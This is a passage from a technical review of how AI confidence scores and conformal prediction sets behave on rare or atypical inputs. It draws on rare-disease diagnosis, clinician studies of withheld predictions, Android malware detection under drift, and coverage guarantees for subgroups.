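On ultra-rare diseases, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better in some models than in others. Error-ranking AUROC was 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as guessing, and 0.57, 0.78 and 0.91 for three Qwen models of increasing size. Even for the largest of these, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, stated confidence could not be used to pick out a useful set of answers, because the model was right for only 4.3% of the patients. Many of its answers also had the same stated confidence, so the most confident group that Jiang and colleagues could separate out contained 16% of the patients, and 16% of the answers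 in that group were right.

They also tried the average probability of the model's tokens as a measure of confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, its AUROC fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to get higher probabilities than right ones. A developer who checked this measure only on the less rare diseases would have had no reason to distrust it.

DeepSeek's models were right often enough on ultra-rare cases for their stated confidence to be useful in choosing which answers to keep. In the most confident tenth of these cases, between 69% and 79% of their answers were right (with ties broken in the models' favour). Selective prediction can therefore work on very rare inputs if the underlying model is accurate enough. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for exam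 questions. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but withholding answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

### The top score and the margin

Tools such as the retriever and Exomiser give each candidate a score instead of a probability. The obvious measure of their confidence is the first candidate's score. Another is the margin, which is the first score minus the second.

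The two can disagree because part of a score may have nothing to do with the particular candidate. Jiang and colleagues write the score of disease d for patient x as

s(d | x) = b(x) + r(d | x)

where b(x) is the same for every disease and r(d | x) measures how well this disease fits compared with the others. A patient with many recorded findings has more chances to match any profile, so b(x) is high. The top score includes b(x), but subtracting the second score from the first cancels it. Take three invented patients:

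| Patient | First score | Second score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty findings, and two diseases fit about equally well | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Six findings, and one disease fits much better than the rest | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Six findings, from a disease missing from the catalogue | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The top score is highest for the first patient, although the choice between the two leading diseases is nearly even. The margin is largest for the second patient, as it should be. But it is also larger for the third patient than for the first, even though no disease in the catalogue fits the third patient well, which is apparent only from the low scores.

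Among patients with ultra-rare diseases, the retriever was right for 45.8% of the tenth with the highest top scores and 81.0% of the tenth with the largest margins. To check the explanation, Jiang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of b(x) from the top scores. This raised the 45.8% to 80.3%, but only with a setting they chose after seeing the results. Exomiser's top score was not useful. It gave 228 patients the same value, and however the researchers broke the tie, Exomiser was right for at most 4.3% of the tenth with the highest top scores.

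These figures for the retriever use the milder correction for overlapping sources. Under the strict correction, the retriever was right in only 12.3% of the cases in the top tenth by margin. This is more than twice its overall accuracy of 5.2%, so the margin is still informative, but a clinician could hardly act on it alone.

The researchers could not use the patient records to test which signal detects a missing disease, because the correct diagnosis was always in the catalogue. They instead used a task in which a search system looks for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. The margin predicted whether the first abstract returned was relevant better than the top score did, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.764. The researchers then hid some of the abstracts, so that some claims had no relevant one left. The margin was the worst of three signals at detecting those claims, with an AUROC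 of 0.65 to 0.70 against 0.70 to 0.74 for the other two.

The raw score isn't always reliable for this second purpose either. In a test that matched disease names to dictionary entries by shared words, names with distinctive words got high scores whether or not the dictionary contained the disease. Correcting for how distinctive the words were raised AUROC by 0.109.

A diagnostic assistant may need one signal for choosing between known diseases and another for noticing that none of them fits. Finding out which signal works for a given system requires labelled cases. Using the margin between the top two scores also requires a single system to score a fixed list of candidate diseases together. Sampling several free-text diagnoses from a language model doesn't provide such a list, because the two highest-scoring samples are often the same disease.

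### Patients with few recorded findings

Jiang and colleagues propose a system that gives every patient the ranked list and flags the cases where the first suggestion is most likely to be right. None of the 217 patients in the sample with only one or two recorded findings got the flag, compared with 24.6% of those with more than fifteen.

The retriever was right for 19.4% of the patients with few findings, not much worse than the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. The patients with few findings did not get the flag because the margin tends to grow with the number of findings. Removing that effect would make the system fairer, but accuracy among the flagged ultra-rare patients would fall from 81.0% to 70.7%.

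Patients with short records are often at a first appointment, seeing a general practitioner, or at a hospital that doesn't record findings in detail. So the flag would mostly go to people whom specialists have already examined closely.

A flag can also do harm. With the same threshold for all patients, regardless of how rare their disease was, 71.0% of the flagged suggestions were right, so about three in ten flagged patients would get a confident but wrong diagnosis. Most of the wrong suggestions named a disease caused by the right gene, which would at least lead to the right test. But some confused a dominant form of a disease with a recessive one, which would lead to wrong advice for the family about the risk to future children.

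### Difficult, incomplete and conflicting cases

The benchmark's records are probably more complete than a real patient's, because curators compiled them after the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues simulated a less complete examination by deleting the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell from 18.6% to 5.6%, and only 21.5% of the most confident tenth of its answers were right. The retriever's accuracy fell from 25.6% to 16.6%, but 62.4% of the tenth of its answers with the largest margins were still right.

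Models' stated confidence on medical questions has long been a poor guide to difficulty. Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, gave 48 models, mostly from 2024, up to 300 specialist exam questions. They measured difficulty by the share of human test-takers who answered correctly. In the six models whose results they broke down by difficulty, accuracy fell on harder questions while confidence stayed about the same. No model's AUROC was higher than 0.626.

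Some newer models have the same problem with photographs. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, showed 318 cases to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' confidence in their first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 and hardly varied. Its correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence on the same cases was between 0.05 and 0.18. Dermatologists' confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but a system that referred cases to a human when the model's rating fell below a threshold would clearly miss the ones that dermatologists found doubtful.

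Missing information is a separate problem from difficulty and needs careful testing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions and added warnings that details might be missing. With the strongest warning, GPT-5's mean confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8% and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers count these small drops as a failure, but no details had been removed from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's confidence would have hardly changed either.

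In their second, more telling test, they replaced the right option in each question with one saying that the information was insufficient. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time, the highest rate of the five models, and GPT-5 only 19.2%. But GPT-5's mean confidence fell to 69.1%, while GPT-4o's was 86.3%. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. So GPT-5 withheld an answer less often, but its confidence was a clearer warning. Both models might have done better if the new option had said "none of these", since the questions still contained all their original information.

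Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key facts from the questions. They measured uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a list of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Removing the facts generally enlarged these lists less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of that difference may arise because the abstain option can itself be added to the list.

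*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that missing information doesn't always justify withholding an answer. One of its examples is a stroke risk score that adds points for each risk factor. If a patient's known risk factors already put the score above the threshold for treatment, an unknown one can't lower it.

Conflicting evidence may be harder for models to handle than missing evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short cases in which a patient's memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. He presented each case in three formats, for 135 trials. Missing information lowered the confidence of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, by about 5 points, but conflicting symptoms did not lower it significantly.

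In cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's and some signs of depression, the model was right in four of nine trials (44%), with a mean confidence of 73%. The nine trials were three cases in three formats each, and this was the worst result among the twelve conditions that had a right answer. The model was otherwise underconfident in this test. GPT-5.5 made no errors in the 108 trials with a right answer, so the failure may not affect stronger models. Testing whether the failure is real would take a larger set of cases with conflicting evidence.

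### How people respond when the AI withholds

Simulations of selective prediction usually assume that clinicians who get no prediction decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. The study used written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none.

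Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of all the wrong scores and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions where the system flagged a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
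| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without the AI. That increase was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

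The clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare them.

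The experiment was also an easier test of selective prediction than a hospital would be. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system can do. The three conditions are common, whereas a clinician who gets no prediction for a rare disease may have little experience of their own to rely on.

Patients who consult an assistant themselves may react differently to withheld answers than clinicians do. The closest evidence comes from personal finance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that always gave advice with one that sometimes withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both cases. Withholding made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make other people less willing.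 If the same holds in medicine, an assistant that often withholds answers could lose the trust of the patients who most need its advice.

Jiang and colleagues' proposal does not withhold the answer entirely, because the system still gives the full list of suggestions for an unflagged patient. They acknowledge that clinicians might read something into the missing flag too.

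## Malware, familiar answers and errors that look typical

The most serious evidence against using atypicality to set confidence comes from errors on inputs that look typical. Lowering confidence on unusual inputs does not affect these errors, and a system that is more confident on familiar inputs will give some of these errors its highest confidence.

Malware detectors are a good place to look for such errors because the programs they judge change from month to month. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps. Its F1 score, a measure of how well it finds malware, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

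Some of the change in malware is deliberate, because malware authors make money by evading detection, as Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending Transcend*. A new family of malware can be indistinguishable from harmless apps in the features that a detector uses. Context also matters, since a request for the phone's contacts is suspicious from a torch app but not from a messaging app.

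Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, consider investigators who get a new batch of Windows files every week and have time to examine only some of them in depth. An analyst may therefore never see an error that looks ordinary.

### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

A classifier can assign a high probability to an input that fits none of the known classes, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measured each input's distance from those classes instead. Their system compresses each program into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to place programs of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. For each class, it finds the centre, the members' median distance from it, and how much those distances vary. If the median distance is 4 and the usual variation is 1, a new program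 10 units from the centre gets a score of (10 − 4)/1 = 6 for that class. CADE takes the program's lowest score over all classes and treats anything above 3.5 as unfamiliar.

In tests on Android malware and network attacks, CADE identified examples of classes left out of training with an average F1 of at least 0.96. But recognising a new class is different from recognising an error. A classifier that has to name the malware family is bound to be wrong about a family absent from its training data, but one that only has to label apps as malicious or benign can still be right about an app from that family.

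Chen and colleagues' detector, HCC, takes the label the classifier predicts for an app and compares the app with nearby training examples. Its score rises when examples with that label are far away, when examples with the opposite label are close, or when the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

Transcendent, a system built by Barbero and colleagues, uses a measure from conformal prediction called credibility. Suppose the classifier predicts that an app is harmless, but only 20 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps fit that class as badly as this one or worse. The prediction's credibility is then 0.02, and the system sends the app to an analyst instead of accepting it as harmless.

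CADE's score, unlike the other two, does not depend on the classifier's verdict. If an app lies among the members of a known malware family but the classifier labels it harmless, CADE still rates the app as familiar, although the verdict is probably wrong. CADE also trains its distance measure without the classifier. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) explains that CADE's network learns to reconstruct the programs and separate their classes, while HCC's is trained together with a classifier.

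### Thirty months of Android apps

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested whether such scores identify errors. In the latest version of their evaluation, AURORA, they trained ten detectors on 67,953 Android apps from 2021 and ran them on later apps, month by month. About one app in ten was malicious. After each month, they updated each detector with correct labels for the 400 apps it was least confident on. They also added conformal credibility to two of the detectors, in two versions each, and scored CADE and HCC in two ways each. They compared the resulting sixteen confidence functions over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

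Predictions on the 1% of apps that looked most familiar by CADE's distance score were wrong 16.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% for predictions chosen at random. Answering only the most familiar-looking apps gave a higher error rate than choosing at random until the share of apps answered reached about 35%.

Scoring the same predictions by the classifier's probability helped, but 9.5% of the most confident 1% were still wrong. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% and 5.5% of its most confident 10%. High-confidence errors are therefore not limited to distance scores. DeepDrebin, a fairly simple neural network, had the confidence scores that best separated errors from correct predictions overall, and it was wrong on 3.9% of its most confident 25%.

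At an error rate of 8.1%, even the largest month in the test, with 5,600 apps, would have about 450 errors. A perfect score could place nearly all of these errors among the 400 most uncertain apps. On average, the sixteen functions placed between 17.2% and 30.6% of errors among those 400, compared with 11.7% for a random selection. The functions gave some information about errors, but analysts who checked only those apps would have missed more than two-thirds of them.

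### Why withholding can lower F1

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector flags 80, of which 50 are malicious. Its precision is 62.5%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 55.6%. Its error rate is 8%, because it raises 30 false alarms and misses 50 malicious apps. A detector that called every app harmless would have an error rate of 10% and an F1 of zero, so F1 is more informative than error rate when malware is rare.

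Now suppose the detector withholds its verdict on 40 apps, and 10 of those verdicts were wrong. The error rate on the rest falls to 7.3%. What happens to F1 depends on which verdicts it withheld:

| | Error rate on accepted apps | F1 on accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds nothing | 8.0% | 55.6% |
| Withholds 40 apps it flagged, 30 of them malicious | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Withholds 40 apps it called harmless, 10 of them malicious | 7.3% | 58.8% |

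In AURORA, Herzog and colleagues set the threshold each month so that a detector would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over the previous six months. This lowered F1 on the accepted apps for nine of the sixteen functions. The table shows some of the results:

| Detector and score | F1 on all apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain | Change in F1 after withholding | Error-ranking AUROC, first and last six months |
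|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, distance from class centres | 38.3% | 18.0% | +4.2 points | 0.56, 0.51 |
| HCC, disagreement with neighbours | 39.1% | 17.2% | +4.1 points | 0.62, 0.48 |
| HCC, classifier probability | 39.1% | 27.4% | −13.3 points | 0.64, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, classifier probability | 38.5% | 30.3% | −7.4 points | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, conformal credibility | 38.4% | 26.7% | +7.0 points | 0.71, 0.61 |
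| DRMD, classifier score | 43.5% | 30.6% | +0.1 points | 0.74, 0.62 |

CADE's distance score was the worst of the sixteen at ranking errors, but using it to choose which verdicts to withhold raised F1. For the same predictions, HCC's neighbour score also ranked errors worse than the classifier's probability did, but gave a much better F1. The worked example shows that this can happen when most of the withheld verdicts are "harmless", because few correct detections are lost.

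A lower F1 on accepted apps doesn't necessarily mean worse protection. In the second row of the worked example, 30 malicious apps go to an analyst, who may well identify them. The share of errors among the most uncertain apps is a more direct test of whether a score identifies mistakes.

The four conformal versions gained the most from withholding, between 6.0 and 7.0 points, but they still declined about as fast as the detectors they were built on. The detectors all lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, and their ability to rank errors fell faster. By the last six months, HCC's neighbour score ranked errors slightly worse than chance.

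### Limits of the malware evidence

These results come from an unusually hard dataset. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older collections of Android apps, where detection was much better and F1 mostly held steady or rose. On one of them, with apps from 2013 to 2018, DeepDrebin placed 70.6% of a month's errors among its 400 most uncertain apps, compared with 11.8% for a random selection. The general failure to identify errors therefore didn't recur on the older collections, although one of CADE's two scores was still the worst at ranking errors in nearly every comparison.

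The evaluation also used adapted versions of CADE and HCC. The adapted HCC learned only whether each app was malicious, while the original also uses the malware family.

Wrong labels may also account for some of the 16.8%. The researchers counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. If two programs wrongly flag an ordinary app, a detector that correctly calls it harmless appears to have made an error on a familiar input. Nobody knows how many of the errors arose this way.

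### How malware comes to look ordinary

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows one way a new threat can look familiar. They trained a network of CADE's type on harmless apps and two families of malware, then gave it apps from a third family, admogo. It placed half of them in or near the region of the harmless apps. Most of the training examples were harmless, and the training didn't teach the network to treat one malware family as more similar to another than to a harmless app. HCC's training does this by treating all malware as weakly similar, and a network trained this way placed the admogo apps with the other malware.

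The admogo apps looked ordinary because of how the first network represented them. Image classifiers have a similar problem when they place a new breed of dog among the familiar ones. In both cases the estimate of atypicality is wrong, and better features can improve it.

If new malware matches harmless apps on every feature a detector uses, the detector can't tell them apart by using those features better. Such malware is typical by Yuksekgonul and colleagues' definition, because it has high probability among harmless examples. The detector needs other evidence, such as what the app does when it runs.

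Accuracy may not fall as inputs become more atypical when someone chooses the inputs to cause errors. A calibrated detector's confidence would match its accuracy. If its verdicts are right 83% of the time on the most familiar apps and 92% of the time overall, it should be less confident on those apps than it is on average.

### Familiar wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

A language model's wrong answer can be familiar even when the question is not. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, from August 2026, tested 22 open models on 12,210 questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For example, on a question whose correct answer was Marie de' Medici, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more popular Marguerite of Valois.

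Accuracy fell from 45% to 3% as the chosen option became more popular, while confidence hardly changed, but the test's design exaggerates this contrast. In its "popular trap" version, every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so a very popular choice is almost certain to be wrong. Nothing in the questions indicates to a model that the options were selected this way. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily with popularity. For one set of questions, it was 46% for obscure choices, 57% for moderately popular ones and 4% for the most popular.

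Comparing versions of the same questions is a fairer test, and it gives a weaker result. The open models averaged 43.8% when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, and 43.3% when all were less popular. The study plots calibration for two models, and their expected calibration error was slightly lower with popular wrong options than with randomly chosen ones. Popular wrong options may sometimes be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

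Stronger models were more affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 67.3% when the wrong options were less popular than the right one to 58.7% when they were more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Popular wrong answers can therefore cause errors, but the study did not measure these two models' confidence, so it doesn't show whether they were also more overconfident.

Another version replaced the right answer with "None of the above" and offered one very popular wrong option and two obscure ones. The open models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the popular option 34% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each obscure option. They chose the popular name modestly more often than either obscure one, but the larger effect was how rarely they rejected all the names.

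### What each kind of error requires of a confidence signal

An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, regardless of the model's answer. A system can detect such inputs by comparing them with that data, provided the features it uses preserve the differences that matter. Measuring how much accuracy falls on these inputs requires labelled examples, because an unusual input may still be easy.

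A model can give a familiar wrong answer to an ordinary input, so detecting the error requires examining the answer as well as the input. If a model names Joseph Story whenever it can't identify the author of an old Supreme Court opinion, its confidence should reflect how often that answer is right in a labelled test, not how consistently the model gives it. Another check is to replace the case name with an invented one. If the model still names Story just as often, its answer probably doesn't depend on the details of the case.

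Any correction to a model's confidence in a popular answer should depend on how often the model is right when it gives that answer to that kind of question. Lowering confidence in every popular answer would be a mistake, because popular answers are often right.

A question about an obscure court case can involve both problems, because the case is an unfamiliar input and Story is a familiar answer. Lowering confidence on all obscure cases would reduce average overconfidence, but it wouldn't separate the cases where the model has learned who wrote the opinion from those where it defaults to a famous name.

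Disguised malware is closer to the familiar wrong answer, because the app looks ordinary and "harmless" is the usual verdict. A detector's operators need labels for ordinary-looking apps to find out how often that verdict is wrong, but they seldom get them if analysts check only the apps the detector is least certain about. In AURORA, the most familiar 1% was 17 to 56 apps a month, so analysts could have checked all of them with at most 14% of their 400 monthly labels.

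## Prediction sets and what can be guaranteed for rare inputs

An assistant that is unsure of its answer can give a list of candidates, called a prediction set, instead of stating lower confidence. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide how large each set has to be. It guarantees a chosen level of coverage even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, but only on average over all inputs, so coverage can still be low on rare ones.

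### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a model gives every possible disease a probability, and its developer wants lists that contain the right disease 80% of the time. Split conformal prediction, a fast and widely used version of the method, needs calibration cases: patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not see in training. It has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case by how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right disease.
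2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, score every disease in the same way and list all those at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70, and the list includes every disease with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia 92%, the list has one entry. If it is less confident, giving pneumonia 55% and heart failure 35%, the list includes both.

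If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the score of that patient's true disease is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Eight of those places are at or below the threshold, so the list contains the right disease with 80% probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the same reasoning works for any model, scoring rule and number of calibration cases, although a poor model produces longer lists.

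The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. A developer who calibrates on hospital patients and then offers the assistant to the general public violates the condition. Transcendent, the malware detector, ranks new apps against earlier ones in a similar way and needs a similar assumption.

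With the simple score, if the most probable disease has a probability of only 28%, the list is empty, even though this patient should get a long one. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) avoid this by adding candidates from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, so the list grows as the probabilities spread out.

### When the average hides a failure

Suppose lists have 97% coverage on the typical nine-tenths of inputs and 77% on the rest. The average is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, so a developer who aimed for 95% has met the target. But out of every 1,000 inputs, the lists miss the right answer for 27 of the 900 typical ones and 23 of the 100 atypical ones. In a more extreme example from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, a 95% guarantee allows predictions that are always wrong for patients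 under 25, as long as better coverage of older patients makes up for it.

Prediction sets are likely to miss the correct answer more often on rare inputs. The threshold is the same for every input, so the size of a set depends only on the model's probabilities. If the model gives 99% to a wrong diagnosis in an unusual case, the set is small and leaves out the correct diagnosis. Conformal prediction corrects for the model's average overconfidence, but not for any extra overconfidence on atypical inputs.

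Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. They aimed for 95% coverage with APS and RAPS, a variant that penalises long lists because the probabilities of unlikely candidates are noisy. Both methods reached 95% on average but fell short on atypical images and on images where the classifier had low confidence.

They then sorted the calibration images into groups by atypicality and confidence and fitted a separate threshold for each group. This improved coverage in the groups where it had been too low. For APS, it also shortened the average list from 21.3 candidates to 15.6, presumably because the single threshold had made many lists longer than necessary. For RAPS, the average list grew from 4.2 candidates to 9.1. Lists became shorter for high-confidence images and longer for low-confidence ones, where the original RAPS lists had been too short to include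 the right answer as often as they should.

A developer could use this method in practice, because a system can compute both atypicality and confidence before anyone knows the right answer. But the method depends on how well the system estimates atypicality. If the network places a new breed of dog among familiar breeds, the image would get a threshold meant for typical images.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each individual

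A patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like them than for the average patient. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a guarantee this specific can't be useful without assumptions about the data. If the prediction is a range for a number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure, the range must be infinitely wide on average. If the prediction is a list of possible diagnoses, it must include each disease, however implausible, at least 95% of the time.

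The reason is that with precise enough measurements, every patient is unique, so nobody in the calibration data has the same features as a new patient. We normally deal with this by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Without that assumption, we can't infer anything about the new patient from other patients' outcomes.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, namely 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Then at most 5 lists in 1,000 miss the correct answer, and even if all five fall within one subgroup of 100 people, its coverage is still 95%. In general, protecting every subgroup with a share of at least δ this way means cutting the overall miss rate from α to αδ. For subgroups of 1%, a developer would need 99.95% coverage overall, and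 the lists could become very long.

They proved that no method can do essentially better than this, again without assumptions about the data. Suppose all patients come from a fixed register of a billion people, no two of whom have exactly the same features. The tenth with the most surprising outcomes can then be identified by their features, so the guarantee has to hold for that subgroup too. A sample of a few thousand patients will almost never include the same person twice, so no method can use it to tell whether the patients come from this register or from an unlimited population. The method therefore has to cover 95% of the most surprising tenth of outcomes in both cases, which means it can miss only 5% of a tenth, or 0.5% of the total.

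The proof assumes the guarantee must hold for every subgroup, including ones no doctor would think of. Useful guarantees become possible if the developer names a limited collection of groups in advance.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest option is to divide inputs into non-overlapping groups and run the conformal procedure separately in each. The guarantee then holds within every group, because a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases from its own group. The developer needs labelled cases from each group and a way to tell which group a new input belongs to.

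This becomes difficult when a group is small. With 10,000 calibration cases, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about 100 of them, which is enough. A group that makes up 0.1% has about 10. With 10 cases, the threshold for 95% coverage would be the 11th score in the sorted list (0.95 × 11, rounded up), but there are only 10 scores, so the prediction set has to contain every candidate. A group needs at least 19 calibration cases to avoid this at 95% coverage.

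Even 19 cases don't give much assurance. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, so if these happen to be low, the real coverage in that group will be low too. The probability that coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. The 95% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so coverage with the one set they have can be lower.

The groups must also be recognisable from the input. "Patients over 70" is a usable group, but "patients with an ultra-rare disease" is not, because nobody knows the diagnosis yet. Label-conditional coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues call it, avoids this problem. The developer calibrates a threshold for each disease on patients who have it, and lists the disease for a new patient if its score is at or below that threshold. This guarantees coverage for each disease separately. But at 95% coverage, any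 disease with fewer than 19 calibration patients has to appear on every list, so a catalogue with thousands of rare diseases would produce useless lists. Dropping those diseases from the guarantee makes the lists shorter, but then nobody knows how often the lists leave them out for patients who have them.

### Weighting for a known shift

Inputs that are rare in the calibration data are sometimes common where the assistant is used. For example, a clinic for genetic diseases might use a model calibrated on general hospital patients. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by giving each calibration case a weight w(x), which is the frequency of inputs like x in the new setting divided by their frequency in the calibration data. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the calibration scores.

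The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage when the test data resembled the calibration data. Coverage fell to 82.2% when they made certain kinds of measurement more common in the test data, and weighting raised it to 90.8%.

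The researchers knew the correct weights in that test because they had created the shift. In practice, a developer has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. This requires many inputs from the new setting, but not their correct answers. With estimated weights, average coverage was 91.0%, but there were only five input features to compare.

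The method assumes that the relation between inputs and answers is the same in both settings, so a given set of symptoms points to the same diseases with the same probabilities. It also can't help with inputs that never occur in the calibration population, because there are no examples of them to give extra weight to.

Rare groups weaken this method by reducing the amount of useful data. A common formula for the effective sample size is

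effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration patients have a rare kind of case, but half the clinic's patients have it. Each rare case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each ordinary case gets about 0.5, so the ten rare cases account for half the total weight. The effective sample size is about 40, which means the 1,000 labelled patients give about as much information as 40 from the clinic itself.

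The method also reserves some weight for the new patient, whose score is unknown and might be arbitrarily high. For a rare case in this example, that weight is 50/(1,000 + 50), or 4.8% of the total. If it went above 5%, a list with 95% coverage would have to include every disease.

### Coverage over a chosen class of shifts

A developer may not know how the inputs will change, but may know which kinds of change matter. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes each possible shift as a function f(x) that makes some inputs more common and others less common. The developer chooses a class of these functions, and the method guarantees coverage under every shift in that class at once.

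To do this, they replace the single threshold with one that varies with the input. They fit it by quantile regression, a technique that estimates, for example, the value that 95% of scores fall below for inputs of a given kind. For each candidate answer, the method refits the regression as if that answer were right, and keeps the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold. (They found a shortcut that makes this fast.)

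Subgroups are a special case, and here they may overlap, as "women", "over 70" and "few recorded symptoms" do. For a target of 95%, coverage in each group is at least 95%. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

95% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

With 5 groups and 1,999 calibration cases, a group that makes up 10% of the population has coverage of at most 97.5%. For a group of 1%, the second term is 25 points, so the upper limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The lower limit still guarantees coverage for the small group on average, but the group's lists can become too long to be useful. Adding more shifts to the class can cause a similar problem. With as many independent functions as calibration cases, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the method returns every possible answer.

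Gibbs and colleagues used the method to predict the rate of violent crime in 1,994 communities, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% overall but missed the target when they gave more weight to communities with larger Black, White, Hispanic or Asian populations. Their method reached the target under all these weightings, because they had included the weightings in the class. It also improved coverage in the tenth of communities with the highest share of each racial group, although they had not listed those groups separately.

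For features such as age and income, they used a much more flexible class, for which exact coverage is impossible, so the method estimates how far coverage will miss the target. It estimated that coverage would be too low for communities with older populations and too high for those with high incomes. The developer of an assistant could use such estimates to identify which inputs need more labelled cases.

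### Lists and filtered claims from language models

The procedure is easy to apply to a language model when a question has fixed options. The options are the candidates, and each one's score comes from the probability the model gives it. An open question has no such list, because the same answer can take many forms and a long answer can be partly right.

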